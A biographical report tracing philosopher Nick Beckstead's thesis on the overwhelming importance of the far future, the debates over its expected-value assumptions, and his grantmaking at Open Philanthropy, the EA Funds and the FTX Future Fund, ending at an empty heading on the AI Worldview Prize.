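# Nick Beckstead's path from far-future philosophy to grantmaking and AI policy

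## The 2013 thesis and its argument about the far future

Nick Beckstead is an American philosopher whose work concerns how people alive today can affect the very distant future, and what they should do about it. He completed his doctorate at Rutgers University in May 2013 with a thesis titled *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. By July, when Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published an interview with him titled *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Beckstead was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He later directed grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, ran the FTX Future Fund until he resigned in November 2022, and then moved into AI policy, where he co-founded and leads the Secure AI Project. This report uses four terms repeatedly. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence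 and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives.

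### Five steps and four assumptions

Beckstead argues in five steps that, for the world as a whole, what matters most in expectation is doing whatever is best for the long-run course of civilization.

1. Humanity may last for millions, billions or even trillions of years.
2. If it may last that long, the future has an astronomically large expected value.
3. Some things humanity could do would change the course of that future by an amount that is not ridiculously small. Making it one millionth better is enough.
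4. If the future is worth that much and people can change it by that much, then the world's best option is whatever most improves its long-run course.
5. So that is what matters most.

Beckstead uses "matters" to refer only to good and bad consequences, leaving aside duties, justice and how much anyone must sacrifice for later generations. "Humanity" includes any valuable successors, whether or not they belong to our species. He also does not want everyone to think about the far future all day. A financial trader may earn more by following simple rules than by calculating the expected return on every trade, and altruists may likewise do more good by following simple rules.

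Most of the philosophy sits in steps 2 and 4. To value a very long future, Beckstead cuts history into long periods, a century each for example, gives each period a score, and adds up the scores. Four assumptions license the adding:

- Additionality: a period in which people live good lives is better than a period in which nothing of value happens.
- Period Independence: how much a period adds to the value of history does not depend on what happens in other periods.
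- Temporal Impartiality: a period is worth the same whenever it occurs.
- Risk Neutrality: an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

Many economists reject Temporal Impartiality because they discount future benefits at a fixed yearly rate. Beckstead borrows a reply from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose someone leaves broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it, either in 10 years or in 110. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the earlier injury counts as over a hundred times worse than the later one, even though the injuries are identical.

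The four assumptions are weaker than total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being. Because they leave open what makes a period good, Beckstead argues, they do not force anyone to accept what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that some enormous population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Someone who accepts the assumptions can still hold that a century full of lives barely worth living has zero or negative value.

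### Ten billion expected years

How long might humanity last? Beckstead thinks that nobody knows enough to put the chance of surviving another billion years on Earth below 1% or above 99%, so he takes 1% as a cautious floor. Given survival for that long, he puts at least another 1% on our descendants settling other star systems and lasting until the final stars burn out, about 100 trillion years from now. A civilization on many planets would be hard to destroy all at once. The sum is 1% × 1% × 100 trillion years, or 10 billion expected years. (Section 3.1.2 of the thesis misprints the 100 trillion as 10 trillion, which would give only 1 billion. Section 3.3.2 has it right.)

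Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million therefore adds 10,000 expected years. Beckstead compares this with a humanitarian victory that makes the present century go twice as well, which adds one century's worth of value rather than a hundred. He finds it easy to believe that humanity can manage cuts of this size, since it has already tracked most of the large asteroids near Earth, reduced its nuclear arsenals and set up disease surveillance.

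The comparison depends almost entirely on the two minimum probabilities of 1%, which are judgments about how confident a person may reasonably be, not estimates from data. The minimum for settling the stars matters more. Without it, a 1% chance of a billion years yields 10 million expected years, so a one-in-a-million cut in risk is worth ten years, a tenth of what the humanitarian victory achieves. Larger cuts would still outweigh that victory, but the claim that even a one-in-a-million cut does so depends on space settlement.

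The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection to the calculation. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that people who believe existential risk is high should usually value reducing it less, because a humanity that escapes one catastrophe will probably meet another soon afterwards. He uses a risk of 20% this century as an example. If the risk stays at 20% in every later century, a humanity that survives this century can expect about five more. Cutting this century's risk by one in a million then gives a one-in-a-million chance of 500 more years. In expectation, that is a little over four hours, compared with 10,000 years in Beckstead's calculation.

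Pessimists can avoid this problem if they believe that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, which philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports it. Beckstead's figures already contain a hypothesis of this kind. If the risk stays at 20% a century, the chance of lasting a billion years is practically zero, so anyone who gives humanity a 1% chance of lasting that long must also see a roughly 1% chance that the risk will fall almost to nothing. Beckstead more or less accepts this, writing that if a long future is possible at all, humanity must be able to reach a state in which the risk per century is extremely small, perhaps through better political institutions or very effective surveillance technology.

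The dispute is therefore about whether 1% is too generous. A forum reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that the long term still dominates after a hundredfold loss of value, unless lasting safety is almost impossible. On Beckstead's cautious figures, a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk would still be worth 100 expected years after such a loss. That equals doubling the value of the century, which is a very large return. Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against someone who is sure that risk will stay high, but much weaker against someone who is merely unsure. It does show that the figure of 10 billion years mostly reflects one person's credence that humanity will one day become safe, rather than facts about stars.

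### Trajectory changes, broad and targeted

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to define existential risk, had drawn a simple rule from similar reasoning: maximise the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe. Beckstead thinks the rule does not follow. He asks the reader to picture the world's trajectory as a set of graphs showing wealth, technology, happiness and so on over time. Many good deeds have only what he calls proximate benefits, such as a child's restored sight. Others move the world along the same curves a little sooner, as Thomas Edison did with the light bulb, which somebody else would have invented later. A trajectory change alters the curves permanently. One of his examples is the United States Constitution, because its framers could easily have written it differently and it is now hard to change.

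Preventing extinction is the extreme case of a trajectory change. A smaller change, such as a lasting shift in moral values, might be much easier to bring about and might make the whole future a thousandth better without averting any catastrophe. Beckstead therefore advises focusing on trajectory changes in general, including preventing extinction. This rule is broader and better supported than Bostrom's, but it gives less guidance. He still calls existential risk potentially the most attractive target, because preventing extinction helps even if we know very little about the far future. The effects of smaller changes are harder to predict, and he remarks that nobody could have foreseen the lasting effects of the life of Jesus.

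Because of the same ignorance, Beckstead does not choose between broad and targeted efforts. A targeted effort aims at a specific effect on the far future, such as stopping an asteroid. A broad one, such as better schooling for talented children, relies on ripple effects, consequences that spread from one person to the next long after the original act. Beckstead gives a rough calculation of how large these might be. He supposes a 1% chance of war between nuclear powers in the next century, a 1% chance that it becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that this kills everyone. If faster development got the world through the dangerous period in 99 years instead of 100, the risk of war might fall by a hundredth. Multiplying the four figures gives a cut in extinction risk of one in 100 million, worth 100 expected years.

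He then adds that somebody else might produce an equally good calculation in which faster development loses 100 expected years, and he would be open to that. He thinks it unlikely that the effects cancel out. This makes the argument hard to act on. Even a small probability multiplied by 10 billion years gives a large number, so almost everything people do turns out to matter enormously, often with no way to tell whether it helps or harms. When Muehlhauser asked how to make progress, Beckstead suggested comparing causes by how much extra money and talent could achieve in each, and studying how civilization had coped with unprecedented challenges in the past.

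Beckstead also argues that saving a life in a rich country may have larger ripple effects on later generations than saving one in a poor country. Rich countries innovate more, and their workers produce more. By ordinary humanitarian standards, he says, the two lives count about equally, but it had come to seem more plausible to him that saving the life in the rich country is "substantially more important", "other things being equal".

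An obvious objection is that this ranks lives by economic output, which favours people who are already better off. The text supports two replies. First, Beckstead is comparing consequences, not the worth of persons, and he expressly leaves justice aside. Second, his claim assumes that other things are equal, and they are not. Saving a life usually costs far less in a poor country, so the passage does not imply that donations should move to rich ones. Both replies read him correctly, but they do not remove the problem. If far-future effects swamp direct benefits, the ranking by ripple effects ought to guide action, and the lower cost would have to make up for a gap whose size he never estimates. His evidence is also thin. He cites two general facts about rich economies, and he says nobody knows whether faster development lengthens or shortens the expected future. If it shortens it, the productivity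 of workers in rich countries is a reason against favouring them.

### Who counts, and how much

Beckstead writes that he lacks great confidence in the thesis and does not claim that others should have it. He is convinced only that it could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it too little credence. As part of his case, he devotes a chapter to why intuition might fail here, citing experiments showing that people respond weakly to very large numbers and to small changes in probability. A few months later, he told Muehlhauser that the chapter was lopsided because it listed the ways intuition goes wrong but not the ways moral theory does. He also wished he had said more about moral uncertainty. He thought someone who mostly accepts the argument might still have reason not to put too much effort into a single type of concern.

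Additionality fails if a strict person-affecting view is right. On such views, nobody loses anything by never coming into existence, so creating happy people is not good in itself, and extinction is bad only for those who live through it. Beckstead answers with a case he calls Voluntary Extinction, in which everyone agrees to have no children, nobody is upset, and all of them end up slightly better off. On a strict person-affecting view, nothing about this outcome is regrettable. Some defenders count future people whose lives would be miserable but not those whose lives would be happy. Their view has an even worse implication, that an empty future is better than one in which nearly everybody flourishes and a few suffer terribly. More moderate versions give future people less weight. He argues that even with a weight of 1%, the far future is still very important, given how many people it may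 contain.

Beckstead's position has an implication that he agrees is hard to believe. A philanthropist could either restore the sight of ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. The children would have sight along with everything else in a good life, so if possible people count equally, paying the couples looks better. Beckstead accepts this because he finds indifference to extinction harder to believe. A reader who weighs the two cases differently can coherently reject his argument.

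One objection to Period Independence is that good periods are worth less once history has had plenty of them. Beckstead replies with a thought experiment called Our Surprising History. World leaders decide, mainly for the sake of future generations, that a system for deflecting asteroids is well worth its cost. Scientists then discover that people from a now unreachable region of spacetime planted life on Earth, and that long ago a great many of them lived wonderful lives. The leaders conclude that the universe has already had a lot of value, so the system matters much less than they thought. This conclusion seems absurd, but it follows if extra good periods have diminishing value.

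Another of his cases seems to count against Period Independence. In it, a civilization that has lasted 100 trillion years can settle one last planet for a billion more. Most people would think this less important than the same chance for a civilization only a billion years old, but the principle makes the two equal. Beckstead suspects a bias like the one in an experiment where people preferred to save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 over 4,500 in a camp of 250,000, as if the proportion saved mattered rather than the number. He admits that it would take more tests to show that the same bias affects judgments about the planets. Even if it doesn't, he argues, an upper limit on the value of history would hurt his argument only if humanity would come near the limit fairly soon.

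### Long shots

Risk Neutrality causes the most serious problems, and Beckstead has never claimed to solve them. Any single project to prevent extinction will almost certainly make no difference, so its value lies in a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show where such reasoning can lead.

A dying person holds a ticket from God, good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years at 0.999 squared, and so on, each time multiplying the prize by ten and lowering the chance by a mere 0.1%. Every swap looks like a bargain. After 50,000 of them the ticket promises 10^50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and its owner dies that night. (The thesis has an earlier version, The Devil at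 Your Deathbed, with a slip in it. It prints .9999 per trade over 10,000 trades and gives the final chance as about one in 20,000. The true figure would be about 37%, which is hardly a long shot. The stated odds fit .999, so a stray 9 probably crept in.)

Every theory of uncertain prospects must accept one of three implausible conclusions. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something vast enough. They call it timid if at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can justify a tiny extra risk. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

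The four assumptions of the thesis set no ceiling on how good history could be, so they are reckless. Beckstead shows that they also lead to what he calls fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. The value of a housing programme would then depend on the probability that it eventually led to something infinitely good. A ceiling on value avoids fanaticism but brings back timidity. Suppose 10 trillion happy years is close to the ceiling. One coin toss offers those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails; another offers 10^80 happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. A timid person must choose the first toss to avoid risking an extra hour of misery.

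Timid theories also make the best choice here depend on what is happening in unreachable galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas count this as a serious cost, but Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, weakens the objection by showing that a general ban on such dependence leads to contradiction. Replying to an earlier draft of their paper, he describes a lottery in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads, creating two happy lives if that happens on the first flip, four on the second, eight on the third and so on. He then takes two inferior lotteries with the same odds and one life fewer in every outcome. If distant events can never change a ranking, two copies of the better lottery, one here and one far away, must be better than the two inferior ones together. But Russell links the coin flips so that both pairs always produce the same number of lives, which means the better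 pair would have to be both better than the inferior pair and equal to it.

The ban that Russell refutes closely resembles Period Independence, which also makes remote events irrelevant to the value of this period. Restricted versions of the ban survive and still support recklessness, which Russell calls "Fanaticism". He does not know whether recklessness is true, and he finds all the consistent views very strange.

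Beckstead's practical response in 2013 was to use the four assumptions whenever the outcomes are finite. For infinite value, he proposed presuming that whatever is best for the far future also gives the best chance of achieving it, since our descendants will be in a better position to pursue it. If that presumption fails, he proposed switching to a timid theory. He knew that these principles contradict one another, and he recommended using them "tastefully" until somebody finds a consistent set that does better. Physicists likewise relied on Niels Bohr's model of the atom for more than a decade despite its internal contradictions, and mathematicians kept using Georg Cantor's set theory after they had proved it inconsistent.

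The comparison is weak in one respect, because physicists had experiments that could show them when Bohr's model was going wrong. Ethics, as Beckstead himself says, has few external checks of that kind, so his approach has to rely on taste instead. It also gives donors no rule for when a chance is too small to act on. He thinks humanity could collectively achieve the one-in-a-million cut in risk, but a single grant or career will usually achieve far less. The switch to a timid theory never applies to these chances because they are all finite, and nothing else in his approach sets a threshold.

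### The later case for longtermism

William MacAskill, who was studying the same questions, commented on every chapter of the thesis. He and Hilary Greaves later gave the position its standard name, strong longtermism.

Elliott Thornley's *Summary* divides their case into an axiological version, about the value of our actions, and a deontic version, about what we ought to do. The deontic version goes considerably further than Beckstead did, since he defended only a claim about value and set aside questions of obligation. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley give a shorter argument that resembles his: an astronomical number of people could exist, all the consequences of our actions matter, and it makes no moral difference when they happen. They claim only that the long run matters most "in many situations".

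Philosophers have since debated how far the conclusion reaches. The collection *Essays on Longtermism*, which Oxford University Press published in September 2025, includes both supporters and critics. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, cite Beckstead's thesis for their definition and argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view. They leave open whether a more expansive form is also plausible. The difference is large for a funder, because an argument for the first few good projects may not justify moving most of the world's resources. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, written for the same collection, suggest that the standard case may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. Beckstead had made a related reservation in 2013. His claim was about the priorities of the world in general, and he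 noted that the best thing for a particular person to do could vary a good deal more.

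## Research at Oxford and grantmaking at Open Philanthropy

Beckstead was a research fellow until 2014 at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied the largest risks to humanity. He worked there on questions his thesis had left open. In July 2013 he gave a talk on broad and targeted efforts, and a year later he criticised two simple answers to the same problem, that faster innovation matters most and that preventing extreme catastrophes matters most. In an essay of August 2013 he defended the rule that you should believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and cared about accuracy. Someone whose theory recommends actions that are very unlikely to succeed has good reason to want such a rule, because following it keeps his views closer to ordinary judgement.

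He also investigated whether humanity could settle other star systems, since the largest number in his thesis depends on it. The Global Priorities Project published his review in June 2014. He found several books and academic papers by people who thought it possible and none arguing it was impossible. Of the four people he interviewed, only the science fiction writer Charles Stross was pessimistic, and even Stross thought settlement likely if humanity develops advanced AI and robotics.

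Beckstead went through the obstacles one at a time. Stross estimated that accelerating a two-tonne spacecraft to a tenth of the speed of light would take at least 10^18 joules, about five days of the world's electricity output in 2007. Beckstead answered that energy production has grown exponentially for a long time. Another critic, Ed Regis, warned that hitting a grain of salt at high speed would be like meeting a hydrogen bomb. Beckstead calculated that at a tenth of light speed a one-milligram grain would release about as much energy as 100 kg of TNT, which some bunkers and armoured vehicles can probably withstand. He had less to say about Stross's point that an independent industrial civilization would need at least hundreds of thousands of people. He replied that machines able to do nearly all human tasks could build one, but he called this an intuition.

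The review is decent evidence that settlement is physically possible, but it supports less of the thesis than it seems to. Beckstead set no time limit and assumed that no major catastrophe would intervene. The thesis also requires some chance that the settlers would survive until the stars burn out, and evidence about spacecraft doesn't show whether they would.

He and the philosopher Toby Ord also wrote a chapter on managing existential risk from emerging technologies. According to the EA Forum's page *Nick Beckstead*, it appeared in the 2014 annual report of the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser, so he was writing for policymakers well before policy became his job.

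### How Open Philanthropy gave money away

Beckstead joined Open Philanthropy in 2014 as an early employee. His short career summary, *About Me*, gives no reason for the move. The organisation had begun in 2012 as GiveWell Labs, a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). By the time it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

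Open Philanthropy chose causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much more money could achieve. Catastrophic risks scored well on these criteria. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger defined them as risks bad enough to change humanity's very long-term trajectory, which is close to Beckstead's own wording.

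Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, described its approach as "hits-based giving" at a GiveWell research event in San Francisco (GiveWell 2017). A funder might make ten grants and be content if nine achieved nothing, as long as the tenth did enough good to make up for them. His model was the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded crop research that helped start the Green Revolution.

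Helen Toner, who managed the grantmaking process, described it in *Our Grantmaking So Far*. A staff member called the grant investigator, usually the programme officer for that field, heard of an opportunity and found out what the money would pay for, who else might provide it, and what could go wrong. The investigator then needed permission from senior staff to express "strong interest", so that applicants did not waste weeks on hopeless proposals. After that, the investigator settled the details with the applicant and wrote up the argument for the grant. Karnofsky and Tuna gave final approval, and they asked for predictions with probabilities. From mid-2015 most of the money was held in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose host organisation has the final legal say over how it is spent, so Open Philanthropy formally "recommended" its grants.

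Under what Toner called the 50/40/10 rule, senior staff had to agree with the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The officer could spend the last 10% on grants that made no sense to senior staff.

The thesis had given donors no rule for when a chance is too small to act on, and neither did Open Philanthropy. It limited how much an officer could spend without persuading anybody, which was a check on one person's judgement rather than on grants that were unlikely to succeed. The check does very little if the investigator and the senior staff share the same philosophy.

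### Two essays from 2015

Beckstead's main writing at Open Philanthropy was about what the long-term argument implies for a funder. He came from a community that focused almost entirely on extinction, on the view that humanity would eventually recover from anything less. In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015), he argued that this view was wrong for almost every risk except AI, even for someone who cares only about the very long run.

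Beckstead distinguished level 1 events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, from level 2 events, which kill everyone. Level 1 events are much more likely, and civilization might never fully recover from one. If a level 1 pandemic were twenty times as likely as a level 2 pandemic, and had a 5% chance of a permanent effect compared with 100% for level 2, the two would threaten the long-run future equally. These figures are only illustrative. He gave none of his own, but guessed that the total risks to the long-run future from the two levels were in "the same rough ballpark".

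Recovery is uncertain partly because historians do not agree on what caused the Industrial Revolution. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian whom Beckstead consulted, credited an unusual scientific culture in Europe and thought that without it nobody would have developed computers or antibiotics. A catastrophe that hit the few regions strong in science might end such a culture. If progress then stalled for a long time, another disaster could wipe out humanity, or an authoritarian regime could take power and use advanced technology to keep it permanently. Beckstead compared humanity to a sapling that loses 40% of its branches while in the care of someone who knows nothing about trees. That person cannot be sure it will still grow into a redwood.

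Past disasters offer little evidence about recovery. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza each killed about 5% of the world's population or less, and progress continued. The Black Death killed far more, but it came before the rapid progress that a catastrophe might now interrupt. Beckstead was right that this record gives no grounds for confidence in recovery, but it also gives no grounds for choosing a figure of 5% over 0.1%, and at 0.1% extinction would dominate again in the example above. He thought recovery "significantly more likely than not" and said that a change of mind on this could substantially alter what Open Philanthropy funded.

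In the other essay, *Differential Technological Development*, Beckstead (2015) considered whether faster progress in AI would make extinction more or less likely. Advanced AI might be dangerous if it arrived before people were ready, but safe AI might protect humanity from all other risks, so an earlier arrival would mean fewer years of exposure to them. He built a simple model from a 2008 survey of participants at a Future of Humanity Institute conference. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19%, of which AI accounted for 5 percentage points.

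That leaves 14 points for other causes, or about 0.16 points a year if the risk is spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015. In the model, the world avoids that much risk if AI arrives a year sooner. The year of lost preparation would cancel this gain if it raised the risk from AI by about 3.3% of its original size. In Beckstead's example, 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, so each lost year adds 0.125 points and speeding up AI is slightly safer. But if 15 years would be enough, each lost year adds 0.167 points and the result reverses. The result also depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with. For someone who thinks AI is ten times as dangerous as all other causes together, a rise of 0.12% in the risk from AI cancels the gain.

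Beckstead concluded that the net effect was unclear. He had little confidence in the survey and listed eight limitations, including that other risks would not arrive evenly and that AI might not remove them. The model is more useful for showing which estimates matter than for choosing a policy. Funding safety research avoids most of the problem, because it aims to make AI less dangerous whenever it comes.

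### The Berkeley grant and the rest of the portfolio

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy reasoned in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) that an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to enter. A supplement of $200,000 for graduate students and postdocs followed in November 2019, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019).

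Beckstead was the investigator for the renewal, which Good Ventures dates to January 2021. The grant was $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year, up from $1.1 million. Open Philanthropy explained that the longer commitment and larger sum would let the centre expand its research and student training, and added only that it had updated the amount in April 2024. It published no forecast or account of the risks, although Karnofsky and Tuna routinely asked investigators for both, so outsiders still cannot tell what Beckstead expected the grant to achieve. Toner had noted in 2017 that the organisation no longer described every grant in detail but was more likely to do so for large ones.

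Open Philanthropy also named him as investigator for these grants:

- Future of Humanity Institute: $12,250,810 in July 2018 for work on global catastrophic risks, as listed by Longterm Wiki, a site that copies grant records.
- Effective Altruism Foundation: $1,000,000 over two years, with Claire Zabel as the other investigator. Open Philanthropy admitted to feeling ambivalent about the group, whose speculative work on future suffering it thought could backfire if badly communicated.
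- Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks: $250,000 over two years in June 2018, again listed by Longterm Wiki, and a separate $100,000 from Open Philanthropy, mainly for running a call for AI safety research proposals.
- Daniel Dewey, formerly Open Philanthropy's own programme officer for AI risk: $175,000 from Open Philanthropy for summaries of alignment research, meant to help junior researchers.
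- Future of Research, a group that wanted to improve how science works: a $150,000 "exit grant", after $300,000 in 2016.

The last of these belongs to a part of his job that is easy to overlook beside the AI grants. The biography for *Nick Beckstead fireside chat* (2020) credits him with leading the creation of Open Philanthropy's programmes in scientific research and in effective altruism. According to the rationale reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy made the exit grant because it had spent less time on science policy than it expected and could not properly evaluate the group.

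The largest grant on the list went to Beckstead's former employer, and another went to a former colleague. Open Philanthropy relies on investigators who know their field well, and few people worked on these problems, so the person making the case for a grant often had ties to the people receiving it.

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy made its best-known AI grant of the period, giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. As far as the public record shows, Beckstead was not responsible for it. Karnofsky led the partnership, joining OpenAI's board and overseeing its safety and governance work with one other member. Open Philanthropy (2017) did not name the investigator or mention Beckstead in its long explanation of the grant. It expected the benefit to come mostly from influence over OpenAI, not from the money itself. But it acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing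 AI, so the grant raised the question that Beckstead had not settled with his model.

### The Effective Altruism Funds

Early in 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, launched funds that let donors leave the choice of where their money went to an expert. Beckstead managed two of them, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Community Fund. By the following summer each had made one grant. The Long-Term Future Fund had given about $14,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and had more than $1 million unspent. The Community Fund had given about $83,000 to a Swedish effective altruism group and had almost $600,000 unspent.

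Donors complained that the money was going unused, that they heard almost nothing, and that the website had led them to expect support for new organisations. Beckstead told them in April 2018 that he was a few months behind a schedule he had not published. He lacked the time to vet small new projects, and he feared that bad ones would represent important ideas poorly or keep better ones from starting. When the complaints grew in July, he explained that he could make most of the grants he wanted through Open Philanthropy, which had far more money. He regretted some of the website's wording about new organisations.

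He then paid out everything at once. The report on the grants, Beckstead's *July 2018* (2018), carries a payout date of August 15 and lists about $917,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $526,000 from the Community Fund. Five established organisations shared it:

| Organisation | Long-Term Future Fund | Community Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $488,994 | none |
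| Founders Pledge | none | $393,939 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | $162,537 | $56,061 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $174,021 | none |
| 80,000 Hours | $91,450 | $75,818 |

Beckstead thought these groups were much less short of money than before, so he suggested they spend the money on saving staff time, for example by buying better electronics or childcare. Some donors were dismayed because they could have picked the same well-known groups themselves a year earlier, and had given to the funds hoping an expert would find something better.

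Beckstead said in a statement included in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Funds* (2018) that he had already told the charity in April he was interested in stepping down. The plan had been for him to make grants that Open Philanthropy could not, without adding much to his workload, but he had found fewer of them than he expected. The charity admitted that it had given other projects priority over the funds and should have been more open about this. Neither Beckstead nor the charity had dropped the plan when the shortage of suitable grants became clear, and donors had kept donating.

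Committees replaced him that autumn. The Centre for Effective Altruism promised grants three times a year and more detailed explanations in *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*, and Beckstead stayed on as an adviser. Toner joined the committee for the Long-Term Future Fund. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists $875,150 in grants from that fund, close to what Beckstead had paid out at one time, but the committee divided it among more recipients, including individuals. It gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $50,000, about a tenth of what Beckstead had given.

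### How the recipients fared

There is little independent evidence on what the money achieved. Coefficient Giving credits the researchers and organisations it has backed since 2015 with "field-defining work" in AI safety, but this is a funder's assessment of its own record and does not trace the work to particular grants. The Berkeley centre did well enough for Open Philanthropy to double its yearly support, though Open Philanthropy had also made the original grant. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, less than six years after its $12 million grant.

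Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $3,750,000 over three years, although it remained sceptical of the institute's research. A very positive review by one outstanding machine learning researcher had persuaded the funder that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy did not attribute the grant to Beckstead.

Hits-based giving makes such grants hard to judge afterwards, since nine failures in ten are acceptable and the tenth grant may take decades to succeed. Grants to reduce extinction risk are even harder to judge, because success means that a catastrophe does not happen. Coefficient Giving now says that where the ultimate goal is this hard to measure, it relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparisons than on formal cost-effectiveness estimates. A funder can count the researchers a centre trains, but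 Beckstead's argument was about the probability of extinction, and no one has measured these grants' effect on it.

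## The FTX Future Fund and its collapse

At the Effective Altruism Funds, Beckstead had too little time to find enough small projects worth backing with the money available. He faced the same problem on a far larger scale in his next job. In November 2021 he became chief executive of the FTX Foundation, a non-profit financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In late February 2022 the foundation launched the Future Fund, which aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle give away $1 billion. It did not explain in its launch announcement why Beckstead had left Open Philanthropy.

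Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, who had decided at 20 to "earn to give", or take a lucrative job and donate the proceeds. Three of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also made major contributions. The fund's initial team was Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill, an unpaid adviser. They described their outlook as very similar to Open Philanthropy's, but they wanted to find out which methods of giving would still work with far more money.

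### Three ways of giving money away

By the middle of 2022 the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, through three channels.

| Channel | Who decided | Usual speed | Grants | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open applications | Fund staff, helped by advisers | About two weeks | 69 | $27 million |
| Regranting | Outside regrantors, screened by staff | Within 72 hours | 168 | $31 million |
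| Staff-led grants | Fund staff | No figure given | 25 | $73 million |

The open call lasted three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4%. It had hoped to reach people outside effective altruism, such as technology founders who had read about existential risk, but most of the promising applications came from effective altruists or people already working on these problems. The team had also asked for projects that could grow very large. It wanted them to start small, but received requests for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. About 12% of applications took longer than two weeks, and the whole exercise took roughly twice as much time as the team had planned.

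A reader on the EA Forum objected that three weeks is too short for someone with a full-time job and no contacts in the movement to work out a fundable idea. The team had wanted a decisive test, but outsiders may have responded poorly only because they heard about the call too late.

Regranting means giving outside people a budget from which they choose or recommend grants. More than 100 regrantors received budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and at least 50 other people could recommend grants without a budget. Staff screened the proposals mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. The FTX Future Fund (2022) wanted regrantors to find new people and projects, so it was less willing to fund organisations that effective altruist donors already supported. It paid regrantors according to the amount and quality of their grants, and it kept their names private. Some forum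 readers thought secrecy would protect regrantors from flattery and constant pitches, though one of them admitted it also made favouritism harder to detect.

Regranting was the team's favourite channel. It took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, and the team would not otherwise have heard of most of the grants. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and proposed paying him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm. In 2018, Beckstead had lacked the time to vet small, new projects like this.

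The programme was less adventurous than it sounds, however. More than half the regrantors had made no grants by June, and 11 large grants accounted for $23 million of the $31 million. Regranting found projects that the staff had not heard of, but the team thought it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without giving the regrantors' judgement any special weight. Open Philanthropy's 50/40/10 rule required this kind of agreement for only half of an officer's grantmaking.

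The staff-led grants were the most conventional and accounted for more than half of the money. The team expected other funders to pay for most of the best ones anyway, and noted that this was the kind of grantmaking Beckstead had done at Open Philanthropy. The largest grants were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes its own grants, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. By that November, both were projects of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, whose boards included Beckstead and MacAskill.

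The Future Fund differed from older foundations mainly in its speed. Open Philanthropy's grants needed several rounds of approval, and the Effective Altruism Funds had promised grants only three times a year, while a Future Fund regrantor could expect an answer in three days. It is unknown whether quick decisions produced worse grants. The team gave its favourable verdict after about four months, when few projects had any results. It planned a proper review for the autumn, when the regranting trial ended, and FTX went bankrupt weeks later.

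### The AI Worldview Prize

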